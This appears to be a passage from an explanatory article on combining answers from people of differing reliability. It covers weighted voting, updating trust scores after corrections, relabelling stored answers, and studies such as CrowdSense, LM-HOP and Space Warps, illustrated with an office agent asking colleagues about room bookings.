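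Anyone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their "free" counts as evidence for "booked". In *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) advise against negative weights if some responders may be malicious, because a liar who knows that the agent reverses his answers can mislead it by telling the truth. They instead give zero weight to anyone who is right less than half the time.

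### Starting odds and longer lists of answers

If the two answers are not equally likely beforehand, the agent adds the logarithm of the starting odds to the total, as if one more person had voted. Suppose nine in ten of these rooms turn out to be free. The starting odds then add 2.20 to "free", which cancels Ann's vote and leaves only Ben's and Cal's votes, so the room is free with probability 69%. The agent should base the starting odds on the right group of rooms. If most rooms are free but most rooms with a calendar entry are booked, it should use the figure for rooms with a calendar entry here.

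A person whose accuracy depends on the true answer needs two weights, one for each answer they can give. The colleague from the confusion matrix above says "booked" for 80% of booked rooms and 30% of free ones, so their "booked" has a weight of ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, and their "free" has a weight of ln(0.7/0.2), or 1.25.

With more than two possible answers, agreement is stronger evidence, because two people who are both wrong may well give different wrong answers. If there are K options and mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the weight becomes ln(p(K − 1)/(1 − p)). Suppose the agent asks which room a meeting is in, and Ann names one room while Ben and Cal both name another. With three possible rooms, Ann is still more likely to be right, at 64%. With five, the two answers are equally likely, and with six or more the agent should believe Ben and Cal. Their agreement is much weaker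 evidence if people who are wrong mostly name the same room.

### Choosing a rule

Over many questions, majority vote among the three colleagues is right 79.2% of the time and the weighted vote 90%. The weighted vote is only as accurate here as following Ann alone, because Ben and Cal can't outvote her even when they agree with each other. Each would need an accuracy above 75% for that. The agent can still use their answers to judge how far to trust hers. Ann is right 95% of the time when both agree with her, 90% when only one does, and 80% when neither does.

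Other groups favour other rules. In this table, a coin settles tied votes.

| Accuracies | Majority vote | Best person only | Drop the worst, then vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 79.2% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 78.4% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 78.4% |
| 80%, 75%, 70%, 60% | 80.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 80% and four at 65% | 81.1% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 82.4% |

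The weighted vote is never worse than the others, since it is the best possible rule when errors are independent and the agent knows everyone's accuracy. But a simpler rule matches it in three of the four groups. In the third group, which Bai and colleagues use as an example, the person at 60% never changes the weighted result, so dropping that person and counting the rest equally gives the same decisions. The weighted vote beats all the simpler rules only in the last group, where it gains just over a percentage point on majority vote.

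Following the best person works when one responder is far ahead and the agent has good evidence of it. It is also safe when the others are likely to repeat each other's mistakes, as the Llama agents did on Berti-Equille's exam questions. Dropping the worst person requires less information, since the agent only has to recognise who performs poorly. But it works badly in small groups, where losing one voter creates ties. In larger crowds, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman found in *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* that removing workers with bad reputations made existing methods for combining labels significantly more accurate on real data.

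### Asking someone else, or declining to decide

When the weighted vote is close, the agent can ask another person. Asking one more person helps only if their accuracy is higher than the agent's current confidence, because otherwise their answer can't change the decision. After Ann says "booked" and the other two say "free", the agent is 80% sure that the room is booked. A fourth colleague who is right 75% of the time can't change its decision, but one who is right 85% of the time can, and asking that person raises the agent's chance of being right to 85%.

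*Wisely Using a Budget for Crowdsourcing* (Ertekin, Hirsh and Rudin, 2012) describes CrowdSense, an algorithm with a similar check. For each new item, CrowdSense gets answers from the two people with the best scores and one picked at random. It then checks whether the result would be close to a tie if the next-best person voted against the leading answer. If so, it gets that person's answer, and otherwise it stops.

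For example, suppose two people with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 say "booked", and a third with 0.6 says "free". The margin is 1.1. If the next-best person, who scores 0.7, also said "free", the margin would fall to 0.4, or 0.1 per voter. With a threshold of 0.2 per voter, CrowdSense would ask that person. If the first three had agreed, the margin after a dissent would have been 0.4 per voter, and CrowdSense would have stopped.

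The algorithm includes a randomly chosen person so that it keeps learning about everyone. An office agent that asked only Ann would never find out that Cal had moved to the desk outside the meeting room. But CrowdSense would need changes before an office could use it, because it is designed to predict the majority opinion of a large crowd. It scores people by how often they have sided with the weighted vote of those it asked, and uses those scores directly as weights. That suits a company that wants to know whether most of its testers like a shoe. On a question of fact, this method has the flaw that let Ben and Cal beat Ann by 1.2 to 0.9.

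The agent can also decline to decide. If it acts only when it is at least 85% sure, it sets aside the 18% of questions on which both Ben and Cal contradict Ann, and it is right on 92% of the rest. If it stored labels only when it was at least 95% sure, it would keep just the answers on which all three agree, about a third of the total. Declining is worthwhile when there is an easy way to settle the matter, such as opening the door of the meeting room, or when the agent can book another room.

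### Letting people say how sure they are

With a fixed weight, all of Ann's answers count equally, even if she saw people in the room one time and guessed another time. The agent could ask her for a probability instead. If she says she is 90% sure, her answer gets a weight of ln 9, and if she says 60%, it gets ln 1.5.

Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*. They had 376 people each rate the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, on how likely they were to be true, from 0% to 100%. One claim was that the first handheld digital calculator was manufactured in the 1960s. The researchers then combined the ratings in several ways and counted a result as correct if it was above 50% for a true claim or below 50% for a false one.

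| Method | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person picked at random | 62% |
| Majority vote, 10 or more ratings per claim | 70% |
| Average of the probabilities, 10 ratings | 73% |
| Average of the probabilities, 100 ratings | 75% |
| Average of the log-odds, 50 or more ratings | 77% |
| Average of the log-odds after correcting each person, 50 or more ratings | 82% |

Averaging log-odds works better than averaging probabilities because it gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. The last row corrects for people whose certainty means little. For each person, Stinson and colleagues estimated a lean towards "true" or "false" and a factor by which the person exaggerates the evidence. If Ben exaggerates by a factor of two, his "90% sure" becomes 75%. Someone whose ratings are unrelated to the truth ends up at 50% on everything and has no effect.

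Correcting everyone by the same amount brought no improvement, because shrinking all the log-odds by one factor never moves the average to the other side of zero. The gain came from knowing who exaggerates, which took 600 claims with known answers, more than any office agent will have. A model that estimated people's accuracy and overconfidence from the ratings alone did about as well as the corrected average, but it had a great many ratings from each person.

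### When the trust scores are wrong

So far the agent has known everyone's true accuracy, but in practice it has only trust scores. Bai and colleagues studied how much errors in those scores matter and found that the accuracy of the agent's decisions changes in steps. This is because a small error usually doesn't change which side wins, while a large enough one flips a decision and lowers accuracy.

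In the office, the agent makes the same decisions with any estimate of Ann's accuracy above 69%. If the estimate is between 50% and 69%, her weight is too small to beat Ben and Cal together, so the weighted vote becomes a majority vote and the agent's accuracy falls to 79.2%. Underrating Ben does no harm, but overrating him does once the estimate of his accuracy passes 86%, because he and Cal can then outvote Ann. Above 93%, Ben outvotes the other two, and the agent is right only 60% of the time.

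Bai and colleagues saw the same tendency in their numerical examples, where overrating people usually did more damage than underrating them. They suggest this is because a highly rated person has so much influence. This tendency supports giving new colleagues cautious scores, although it isn't a theorem, and an agent that underrated Ann badly enough would also do poorly.

Two of their results are theorems that assume the trust scores are unbiased, meaning that people with a trust score of 70% are right 70% of the time on average, though some are better and some worse. The first theorem is that the agent's overall accuracy then equals, on average, the accuracy it calculates from the trust scores. This is because the trust scores determine the rule for picking a winner, and under a fixed rule, each extra point of one person's accuracy changes the agent's overall accuracy by a constant amount,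 so the overestimates and underestimates cancel.

The second theorem limits how much the agent loses by not knowing the true accuracies. If each person's true accuracy lies within δ of their trust score p, and the agent calculates that it will be right with probability A, the loss is at most

(1 − A)/2 × the sum over all responders of δ/(1 − p)

For Ann, Ben and Cal with δ = 0.05, this gives 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.125 + 0.125), or 3.75 percentage points. The actual loss is zero, because errors of that size are too small to let Ben and Cal outvote Ann. In simulations, the loss hardly depended on the number of people.

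These results are reassuring only if the trust scores are unbiased in this sense. Raw shares of correct answers are not, so the agent still needs to pull short records towards the group average. Otherwise, a colleague who got three out of three right would have infinite weight.

### When equal weights are better

Short records can make a weighted vote worse than a plain majority. Suppose three colleagues are each right 70% of the time, so their majority is right 78.4% of the time. The agent doesn't know they are equally good. It gives each of them five gold questions, adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record, computes the weights, and ignores anyone who scores below 50%. By luck, one person often ends up with more weight than the other two combined, and the agent then follows that person alone. Averaged over all possible results on the gold questions,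 the weighted vote is right only about 73% of the time.

The same procedure helps with Ann, Ben and Cal. Testing each of them on five gold questions raises the agent's accuracy from 79.2% to about 84%, because the real differences between them are large enough to show despite luck in the scores. Weighting therefore helps when people differ by more than the error in their scores. Pulling the scores more strongly towards the average reduces the damage when they don't. With ten imaginary questions added at the group's average of 70%, the accuracy of the vote among the three equal colleagues recovers to about 77%.

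Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, works out how many items a weighted method needs before it overtakes a plain average. The judges are language models that rate texts, such as summaries, on a scale. The method uses only these ratings to estimate each judge's reliability, which is the correlation between its ratings and the true quality of the texts. In an example with five judges whose reliabilities range from 0.4 to 0.8, the theory predicts that the weighted method has a 50% chance of beating the average after 23 items and a 90% chance after 53. Simulations were slightly less favourable, with the method ahead in 47% of trials at 25 items and 96% at 100. Halving the spread in reliability would require about four times as many items, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the spread.

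Ahn also compared several rules on real texts that humans had rated, using 100 random panels of five judges. The figures below are rank correlations with the human ratings when each rule learned from only 50 texts.

| Rule | News summaries | Dialogue replies | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.715 | 0.441 |
| Only the judge who agrees most with the others | 0.530 | 0.674 | 0.440 |
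| Average without the judge who agrees least | 0.538 | 0.719 | 0.452 |
| Average weighted by agreement | 0.534 | 0.718 | 0.448 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.702 | 0.420 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.728 | 0.450 |

The Dawid–Skene model did worse than the plain average on all three tasks with 50 texts, but better on all three with the full sets, which range from 360 to nearly 20,000 texts. It does poorly on small sets because it has to estimate many values. On a five-point scale, it needs 20 separate probabilities for each judge, while AGORA needs only five numbers because it uses the order of the ratings.

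Dropping the judge who agreed least is hardly more complicated than averaging, and it produced much of AGORA's gain on summaries and a slightly larger gain than AGORA on translations. Relying on one judge was the riskiest of the simple rules, with a clear loss on dialogue. All the differences are modest, and people answering yes/no questions may behave differently from language models that rate texts. Still, an agent with a few dozen answers per colleague has little reason to use anything more complex than cautious weights.

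### One record or several

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey compared such algorithms for deciding whom to trust in *Asking Questions and Developing Trust*, at the 2009 symposium. Researchers can easily fill a room or a phone with sensors, but labelling the resulting data accurately is hard. The three wanted an agent to ask many people at once for help. They also studied how a computer can collect labels from people while they use different technologies.

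The same three researchers examined one part of that decision more closely in a paper on product recommendations, *Online Selection of Mediated and Domain-Specific Predictions for Improved Recommender Systems* (2009). Their system predicts whether a customer will like a product by taking a weighted vote among reviewers. All reviewers start with equal weights, and those whose ratings turn out closest to the customer's own gain influence. The weights therefore reflect shared taste rather than factual accuracy. The system can keep separate weights for each kind of product, such as books and DVDs, or a single set for everything.

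Using separate weights for each kind of product avoids a serious error. In an artificial test, each reviewer matched the customer perfectly on one kind of product and never on the others. The system with separate weights predicted every rating correctly once it had learned the weights. With a single set of weights, the system got every prediction wrong, because all the reviewers looked equally good and the wrong ones outvoted the right one.

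However, separate weights take longer to learn. If the same reviewer is best for everything, a system with ten kinds of product has to learn that ten times. On two large sets of real reviews, about half of the customers got better predictions from separate weights and half from a single set. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore had the system choose between the two for each customer, and confirmed on another set of real reviews that this improved the predictions. The office agent could likewise keep separate scores for Ann's answers about her own floor and the floor upstairs, as well as a single score for all her answers, and use whichever kind has picked the right answer more often.

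## Changing trust after an answer is corrected

Suppose the office agent believed Ann, found the team another room, and then heard from the office manager that the small meeting room had been free all along. The trust scores that made the agent side with Ann are now out of date, and other decisions may have relied on them too. The agent can handle the correction in five steps:

1. Look up the question, everyone's answers and the answer it accepted.
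2. Estimate how likely the correction is to be right.
3. Lower the scores of the people who gave the wrong answer, and raise the scores of those who gave the right one.
4. Recalculate any stored labels that relied on the old scores.
5. Retrain any model that learned from labels that have changed.

The agent should also check whether the facts changed between the answer and the correction. If somebody cancelled the booking at noon, Ann's answer at nine was correct, so the agent should update the entry and leave her score unchanged.

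### Counting right and wrong answers

In the simplest update, the agent keeps a count, a, of each person's right answers and a count, b, of their wrong ones. These include any imaginary answers the agent started with. Each new answer adds one to a if it is right or to b if it is wrong. The two counts define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible accuracy p is. The curve's height is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and the distribution's average, a/(a + b), is the trust score.

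The correction changes Ann's record from 9 right and 1 wrong to 9 right and 2 wrong, which lowers her trust score from 0.90 to 0.82. The agent still believes her over Ben and Cal. Ben and Cal are each right 60% of the time, so together they multiply the odds of their answer by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, while Ann multiplies the odds of hers by 9/2, or 4.5.

| Ann's new errors | Record | Trust score | Ann's odds | If Ben and Cal both disagree with her |
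|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 and 1 | 0.90 | 9.00 | Ann wins |
| 1 | 9 and 2 | 0.82 | 4.50 | Ann wins |
| 2 | 9 and 3 | 0.75 | 3.00 | Ann wins |
| 3 | 9 and 4 | 0.69 | 2.25 | Level |
| 4 | 9 and 5 | 0.64 | 1.80 | Ben and Cal win |

The table holds Ben's and Cal's scores fixed. If each started with 6 right and 4 wrong and was right whenever Ann was wrong, their scores would rise as hers fell, and they would outvote her after her second error.

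Trust also takes longer to regain than to lose. After one error, Ann needs nine more right answers to get back to 0.90.

A longer record makes the score much steadier. If Ann had 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, one error would lower her score only to 0.89, and it would take 30 to bring her level with Ben and Cal. De Alfaro, Polychronopoulos and Shavlovsky (2015), in *Reliable aggregation of boolean crowdsourced tasks*, keep a Beta distribution for each person because a single number can't distinguish two people with the same average but very different amounts of evidence.

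### When the corrector may be wrong

The office manager can be wrong too. Suppose only Ann has answered, and the person who contradicts her is also right 90% of the time. If booked and free are equally likely beforehand, the two answers cancel out, leaving a 50% chance that Ann was wrong. The agent should therefore add half a right answer and half a wrong one to her record, bringing it to 9.5 right and 1.5 wrong. Her trust score falls only to 0.86.

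The agent works out the probability that Ann was wrong, given everything it has heard, and counts that fraction of an error against her. If the corrector opened the door and looked, and such reports are right 99% of the time, there is a 92% chance that Ann was wrong, and her score falls to 0.83. If the corrector is Ben, Ann is still six times as likely to be right as he is. The agent counts a seventh of an error against her, and her score still rounds to 0.90. Ben's score falls from 0.60 to 0.56 because he contradicted her.

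An agent that gives full credit to whoever spoke last will base its trust on speaking order rather than accuracy. Suppose Ben always answers after Ann, and the agent treats every disagreement as a correction. They disagree on 42% of questions, and Ann is right in six out of seven of those cases. The agent marks her wrong each time, so her trust score moves towards 0.58, the rate at which Ben agrees with her. Ben's score moves towards 1 because nobody speaks after him, so the agent ends up trusting the less accurate colleague completely.

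Asking more people to confirm the correction helps only if they could catch a mistake in it. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) study checkers who share a bias. Their system jointly tracks the possibility that the stored label is right and the possibility that it is wrong but the checkers' bias makes them approve it. If both lead to approval equally often, the system can't use further approvals to tell them apart.

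Suppose a label has an 80% chance of being right, a 10% chance of being wrong in a way the checkers share, and a 10% chance of being wrong in an ordinary way. Checkers approve right labels and shared mistakes 90% of the time, and ordinary mistakes 30% of the time. The agent's confidence that the label is right should never exceed 89%, however many approvals it collects. An agent that treated the approvals as independent would be 99.6% sure after ten.

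Instead of asking for approval again, the system can request a fresh label, refer the question to someone for a final decision, or leave it unresolved. An office agent could ask "Is the room booked or free?" without revealing the current answer, or send someone to look. Where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, tracking the two possibilities together cut the expected cost of checks and mistakes by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking them separately. The gain is small for a fairly complicated method, which also requires knowing how often the checkers approve each kind of label. The warning about repeated approval is more useful to an office agent than the full system.

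### Multiplying, adding and forgetting

Littlestone and Warmuth's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1991) updates trust by multiplying instead of counting. As lecture slides from George Mason University describe it, everyone starts with a weight of 1, and the agent accepts the answer with more total weight behind it. If that answer proves wrong, the agent multiplies the weight of everyone who gave it by a number β between 0 and 1. With β = ½, Ann outvotes Ben and Cal after they have misled the agent just twice. Their first joint mistake leaves them with half a vote each, which ties them with Ann, and the second leaves them with a quarter each.

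This rule comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on independent errors or stable accuracy. Lecture notes from Princeton University prove that the number of mistakes M satisfies

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

where n is the number of people and m is the number of mistakes the best of them makes. The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at n. Whenever the agent is wrong, at least half the weight was behind the wrong answer, and halving that part reduces the total to at most three quarters of what it was. The best person's weight never falls below (½)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. So (½)^m ≤ n × (¾)^M, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

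If Ann makes 10 mistakes in 100 questions, the agent makes at most 27, even if Ben and Cal are always wrong on the same questions. A majority vote could make 40. But if everyone's errors are independent, a majority vote makes only about 21, so the limit of 27 is mainly useful as protection against bad cases.

A gentler penalty gives a better guarantee over the long run. The University of Bonn's *Algorithms and Uncertainty* (2020), another set of lecture notes, considers multiplying the weight of each person who was wrong by 1 − η, which gives M ≤ (2 + 2η)m + 2 ln(n)/η. With η = 0.1 and three people, the limit is 44 mistakes when the best person makes 10, and 2,222 when the best person makes 1,000. Halving the weights would give a limit of 2,414 in the second case. If the agent follows a person picked at random in proportion to weight, each 2 in the formula becomes a 1, so in the long run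 the agent makes only slightly more mistakes than the best person. *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1996) improves the worst case without randomness by replacing the powers of β with sums of binomial coefficients.

*The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (2012) surveys uses of this method in many fields. The method suits an office less well, because its guarantee assumes that everyone answers every question and that the agent always learns the truth afterwards. Only mistakes change the weights, so someone who made ten mistakes in 100 answers can end up with a weight of 1/1,024, while a newcomer whose only answer was wrong still has a weight of ½.

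Da Silva's rule for the disagreeing parents instead adds a fixed step α to a parent's credibility r when the robot's driving improves after that parent's feedback, and subtracts α when it gets worse. The robot then multiplies the parent's later feedback by r. Da Silva argues that this gives parents a reason to judge each drive honestly, since a parent who always praises their own style will lose influence.

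An additive score is a poor measure of accuracy because it mostly rewards people for answering a lot. Ann, who gets nine answers right and one wrong, gains eight steps, while Ben gains 20 by getting 60 right and 40 wrong. The score also has no floor, so if a parent's score fell below zero, the robot would treat their praise as criticism.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* describes a current system for sorting shop products into price categories. The system also uses additive steps, but keeps the weights within limits. Each person's weight rises when they agree with the weighted consensus, falls when they disagree, and stays the same when they abstain. The final weights depend on the order in which items arrive, because early weights influence the consensus that determines later ones. Joint mistakes like Ben and Cal's are also a problem here,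 since agreeing with a wrong consensus raises a person's weight.

All these rules can be slow to reflect a change in someone's accuracy. Suppose Cal has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, then moves to the desk outside the meeting room and becomes 90% accurate. After 20 more answers, 18 of them right, plain counting gives him a score of 65%. The agent can adapt faster by multiplying both counts by a number slightly below 1 before each update, so that old answers gradually count less. If it has used 0.95 from the start, Cal's score after the same 20 answers is about 79%. The drawback is a noisier score, which never becomes more precise than an ordinary average of about 39 answers.

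Bonald and Combes, in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, give one method for people whose accuracy changes and another for people whose accuracy doesn't. Both methods estimate accuracy from how often people agree. They update the agreement rates after each question and then discard the answers, so an agent using them can't go back to those answers after a correction. The guarantees require the average error rate of n people to be below ½ − 1/n. For three people that limit is one in six, so the guarantees don't cover Ann, Ben and Cal, whose error rates average three in ten.

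### Letting later answers revise earlier credit

Charging fractions of an error works even when no one ever gives the agent a definite correction. Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, in *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification*, present a method that treats each new answer as a possible correction of the earlier ones. It has two steps:

1. Estimate the person's accuracy as a/(a + b) again, with each past answer adding the current probability that it was right to a, and the rest to b.
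2. Add that person's log-odds weight to the side they chose.

A person's credit for an old answer changes as more answers arrive, because the first step uses the current probabilities. When only Ann has answered, saying that the room is booked, she gets credit for 0.9 of a right answer. Her credit falls to 0.8 when Ben and Cal say the room is free, and to 0.04 when someone looks inside and reports that it is free.

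The fast version processes answers as they arrive and takes about as long as majority vote. Its early decisions are less accurate because it has little evidence yet about who is reliable. A slower version runs a separate calculation for each question and processes that question's answers last, when it has more evidence about the people who gave them.

On simulated answers, both versions made far fewer mistakes than majority vote. The results on real answers were mixed:

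| Task | Majority vote | Fast version | Slower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 24.1% wrong | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| Ducks | 30.6% | 40.0% | 40.5% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 10.0% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Order of events | 5.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| Relevance of web pages | 25.7% | 25.1% | 23.9% |

Majority vote did best of the three on three of the five tasks. On the duck pictures, every method that estimated people's accuracy was wrong about 40% of the time. This suggests that many people shared a misconception, and that the methods overestimated their accuracy because they agreed with each other. Manino and colleagues conclude that majority vote is a robust choice in most settings.

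### Going back over stored labels

When Ann's score changes, so does the agent's confidence in its labels for other questions. Suppose it has stored 100 labels from questions that all three colleagues answered. The labels most at risk are the 18 or so on which Ann alone disagreed with the other two, where the agent was 80% sure of her answer. After she makes one error, it is only 67% sure, and it should withdraw those labels if it stores only labels that are at least 75% certain. After four errors, all 18 switch to Ben and Cal's answer. The other 82 labels stay the same throughout, because at least one colleague agreed with Ann.

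Relabelling can also add errors. If Ann is still right 90% of the time and was just unlucky, switching those 18 labels fixes about four and makes about 14 correct ones wrong. The agent should therefore require more evidence to replace a label than to mark one as doubtful.

*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) applies this idea to items linked in a network, such as papers that cite one another. A language model labels some of the items, and a second model learns from those labels and the links. When the second model's prediction differs from a stored label, the method uses the neighbouring items to decide whether to overwrite the label, and requires stronger support from them in parts of the network where labels are more reliable. Some of the changes replaced correct labels with wrong ones, but overall they improved accuracy in nine of ten settings.

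Early labels are worth rechecking even if nobody complains, because the agent chose them when it knew least about its colleagues. *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that goes through the answers twice. The first pass updates each person's counts after every question, and the second redoes every label using the final trust scores. The second pass takes little extra computing and can substantially improve accuracy.

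After relabelling, the agent should recalculate everyone's counts from the beginning, because adding to the old ones would count the same answers twice. De Alfaro and colleagues found that an older method, which repeatedly passed evidence back and forth between people and items, did best after a few rounds and then got worse as it reused the same evidence. That method could also let a newcomer who agreed once with a highly trusted person inherit much of that person's reputation, so the agent should count one agreement with Ann as at most one right answer.

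The agent can ask again about labels that remain doubtful. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) proposes training a model to find the labels most likely to be wrong, rather than rechecking at random. It also argues that asking one expert again can be mathematically equivalent to asking a pool of experts, which would be useful because accurate people cost more. This holds only for random slips, such as misreading a blurry picture, and not for mistakes like Ben's, which came from relying on the wrong sheet on the door.

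If a model was trained on the changed labels, the agent may need to retrain it. The price-category system retrains a category's model after collecting enough new labels, and replaces the old model only if the new one passes a test on items kept out of training. An office agent could do the same with its email classifier, since retraining after every correction would mostly fit the model to noise.

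### A robot without a perfect supervisor

*Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) addresses a harder version of the problem. A robot moving through a building is often unsure where it is, and can ask the people in nearby offices. They may be out, busy or mistaken, so the robot has to learn how available and accurate they are while it does its job. Earlier methods let a robot learn by consulting a supervisor who was always available and always right.

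In the model, each person has a known location and a known penalty for being interrupted, along with an availability (the chance that they reply) and an accuracy (the chance that a reply is right). The robot incurs the penalty only if the person replies. Asking the same person again brings no new information, so if no one replies, the robot carries on without help. The robot chooses its route and whom to ask by using these details in a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to plan when an agent is uncertain about its situation.

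The learning algorithm, LM-HOP, repeats four steps:

1. Either follow the current plan or take a random action to learn something new.
2. After asking for help, update the estimates of availability and accuracy for every place the robot might be, in proportion to how likely it is to be there.
3. Test whether the replies differ from what the plan assumed by more than chance would explain.
4. If so, make a new plan with the new estimates.

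Suppose the robot thinks there is a 75% chance that it is outside one office and a 25% chance that it is outside another. If nobody answers, the first occupant gets three quarters of the blame and the second gets one quarter. For the third step, suppose the plan assumed that someone replies 70% of the time. If they reply to 11 of 20 requests, the shortfall could easily be chance. If they reply to only nine, the robot makes a new plan. (As printed, the algorithm takes random actions more and more often over time, the reverse of usual practice, which may be a misprint.)

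Rosenthal and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small simulated problem. The robot makes one move, which takes it to either of two places, each with a person it can ask. The correct next move depends on where the robot is. It gains 10 points for a correct move, loses 10 for a wrong one, and loses 1 for each reply it receives. When the two people were actually available 70% and 40% of the time, the algorithm estimated 67% and 41%. It made a new plan 20 to 30 times when learning availability alone and 30 to 40 times when learning accuracy as well. Earlier methods needed between a thousand and a million new plans on problems of similar size.

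| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always explore | −0.215 |
| LM-HOP | 3.021 |
| Always follow the current plan | 4.742 |
| Best plan, with true accuracy and availability known | 5.577 |

These figures don't fit the paper's conclusion that the algorithm earns "consistently higher reward" than both simpler strategies. Always following the current plan earned over 50% more than the algorithm. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that this strategy did very badly when it started on the route with the less available person and well otherwise, and they believe their algorithm is better because it avoids such uneven results. That is an argument that the algorithm is more reliable, but the paper doesn't report how much the rewards varied.

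The robot also has little to gain from asking in this benchmark. Its first move takes it to the expected place 75% of the time, so a robot that never asked would average 5 points (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10), more than LM-HOP earned and not far below the best plan. A test in which the robot badly needed help would show more clearly whether learning about people is worth the effort.

Rosenthal and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimates may never reach the true values. If one person is always in and the other never is, the robot will attribute some of the unanswered requests to the person who is always in, because it isn't sure whose door it is at. The accuracy estimates have the same problem because the robot judges replies against its own belief about where it is. When that belief is wrong, the robot lowers its accuracy estimate for a person who gives the right answer.

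They then planned a route on a map of a 37-office section of their building, using availability data from a study of its occupants. The route was longer but passed people who were more likely to be in. This shows the model can change a realistic plan, though it doesn't test whether a real robot would arrive more often.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

In practice, the agent learns about only some of its mistakes, though we have assumed so far that it learns about all of them. It hears when a team walks into a room that is in use, but seldom when a room it thought was booked stood empty.

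This distorts the scores however the agent treats answers that draw no complaint. If it counts them all as right, a colleague who always says "booked" gets a perfect score, because that answer never draws a complaint. If half the rooms are booked, that colleague is right only half the time. Ann, who errs equally often in both directions, gets 95% instead of 90% and ranks below that colleague.

If the agent updated the scores only after a complaint, Ann's right answers would no longer count, and the people who answer most would lose the most trust. For example, if Ann starts with 9 right and 1 wrong and makes ten reported mistakes in her next 100 answers, her record becomes 9 right and 11 wrong, and her score falls to 0.45.

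A better approach is to check some answers at random, whether or not anyone complains. Suppose the agent investigates every accepted "free" answer but only a random one in ten accepted "booked" answers. It can count each checked "booked" answer ten times to make up for the nine it didn't check. If it checks 10 out of 100 and finds one wrong, it estimates that ten were wrong. The estimate is rough, since each mistake found in the sample adds ten to it, but it isn't biased towards people who say "booked".

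### Space Warps

Space Warps, a citizen-science project, has used these methods for over a decade. Volunteers search telescope images for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant object into arcs or multiple images. Lenses are very rare, so a volunteer could be right about most images by always answering "no lens". The project therefore scores each volunteer's accuracy separately on images with lenses and images without them.

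*Space Warps* (2015) describes the first search, in which about 37,000 volunteers examined 430,000 images. The project mixed in training images with known answers, some containing simulated lenses and others that experts had judged empty. At first, two in five images were for training. The share fell in stages to one in ten as a volunteer gained experience, and the researchers kept it there so that people would stay alert. After each training image, volunteers learned immediately whether they had been right, and the project updated their scores.

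*Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which searches images from the Euclid space telescope. Each volunteer has two scores, one for lenses and one for non-lenses, both calculated as (1 + number right)/(2 + number seen). A newcomer starts at 0.5 for both, so their answers have no effect on the result. Suppose a volunteer has recognised eight of ten simulated lenses and nine of ten empty images. Their scores are 0.75 and 0.83, so when they report a lens, the odds that there is one rise by a factor of 0.75/0.17, or 4.5. An image starts with a 1 in 2,000 probability of containing a lens. If six such volunteers all report one, the probability rises to 81%.

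The project stops showing an image once its probability of containing a lens falls below 1 in 100,000 and at least six people have seen it, or once 25 people have seen it. Holloway and colleagues treat the results as scores rather than true probabilities, because volunteers may find simulated lenses easier or harder than real ones.

The 2015 paper tested how much this learning helps by repeating the analysis with every volunteer's scores fixed at 0.75. With fixed scores, the search found fewer than 80% of the simulated lenses in the first stage and fewer than 60% in the harder second stage, compared with about 90% in both, and very few false alarms, when scores could change. Redoing the second stage with each volunteer's whole history seemed to help a little more, though the test set was too small to be sure. Volunteers earn trust only on the training images, so they can't raise their scores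 by agreeing with a mistaken crowd.

The project still needs experts to grade the best candidates, and the experts disagree. Holloway and colleagues score each expert against the average grade the other experts gave the same images, then recalculate the grades to allow for some experts being more optimistic than others. This corrects for one expert's bias, but it can't detect optimism that most experts share.

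The Euclid search also includes random checks for mistakes that nobody would report. Neural networks first sorted 68 million objects, and volunteers normally saw only those with high scores. Holloway and colleagues also showed them 50,000 objects chosen at random, and showed experts random samples of what the volunteers had seen. They estimate that the search found about 73% of the definite lenses in the area, but only 34% of definite and probable lenses combined. Without random checks, they would have had little idea how many lenses the networks and volunteers had missed. Networks retrained on lenses that earlier networks found can also become better and better at finding only that kind, and the checks guard against this.

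### Choosing whom to ask next

Testing people more makes their scores more precise but leaves fewer answers for real questions. *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026), another study of Euclid images, measured this trade-off with 769 volunteers who graded possible lenses on a four-step scale. The researchers tried treating the whole crowd as one person, with a single set of scores based on 2,000 test answers. This worked well after only four answers for images that clearly showed no lens, but individual scores reached a confident result much faster for definite lenses.

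The study also suggests using experts where their advantage over volunteers is largest. On images without a lens, one researcher's grade was worth only 1.9 volunteers' grades, but the researchers' advantage was larger on definite lenses. An office agent could likewise save Ann for the questions that the others often get wrong.

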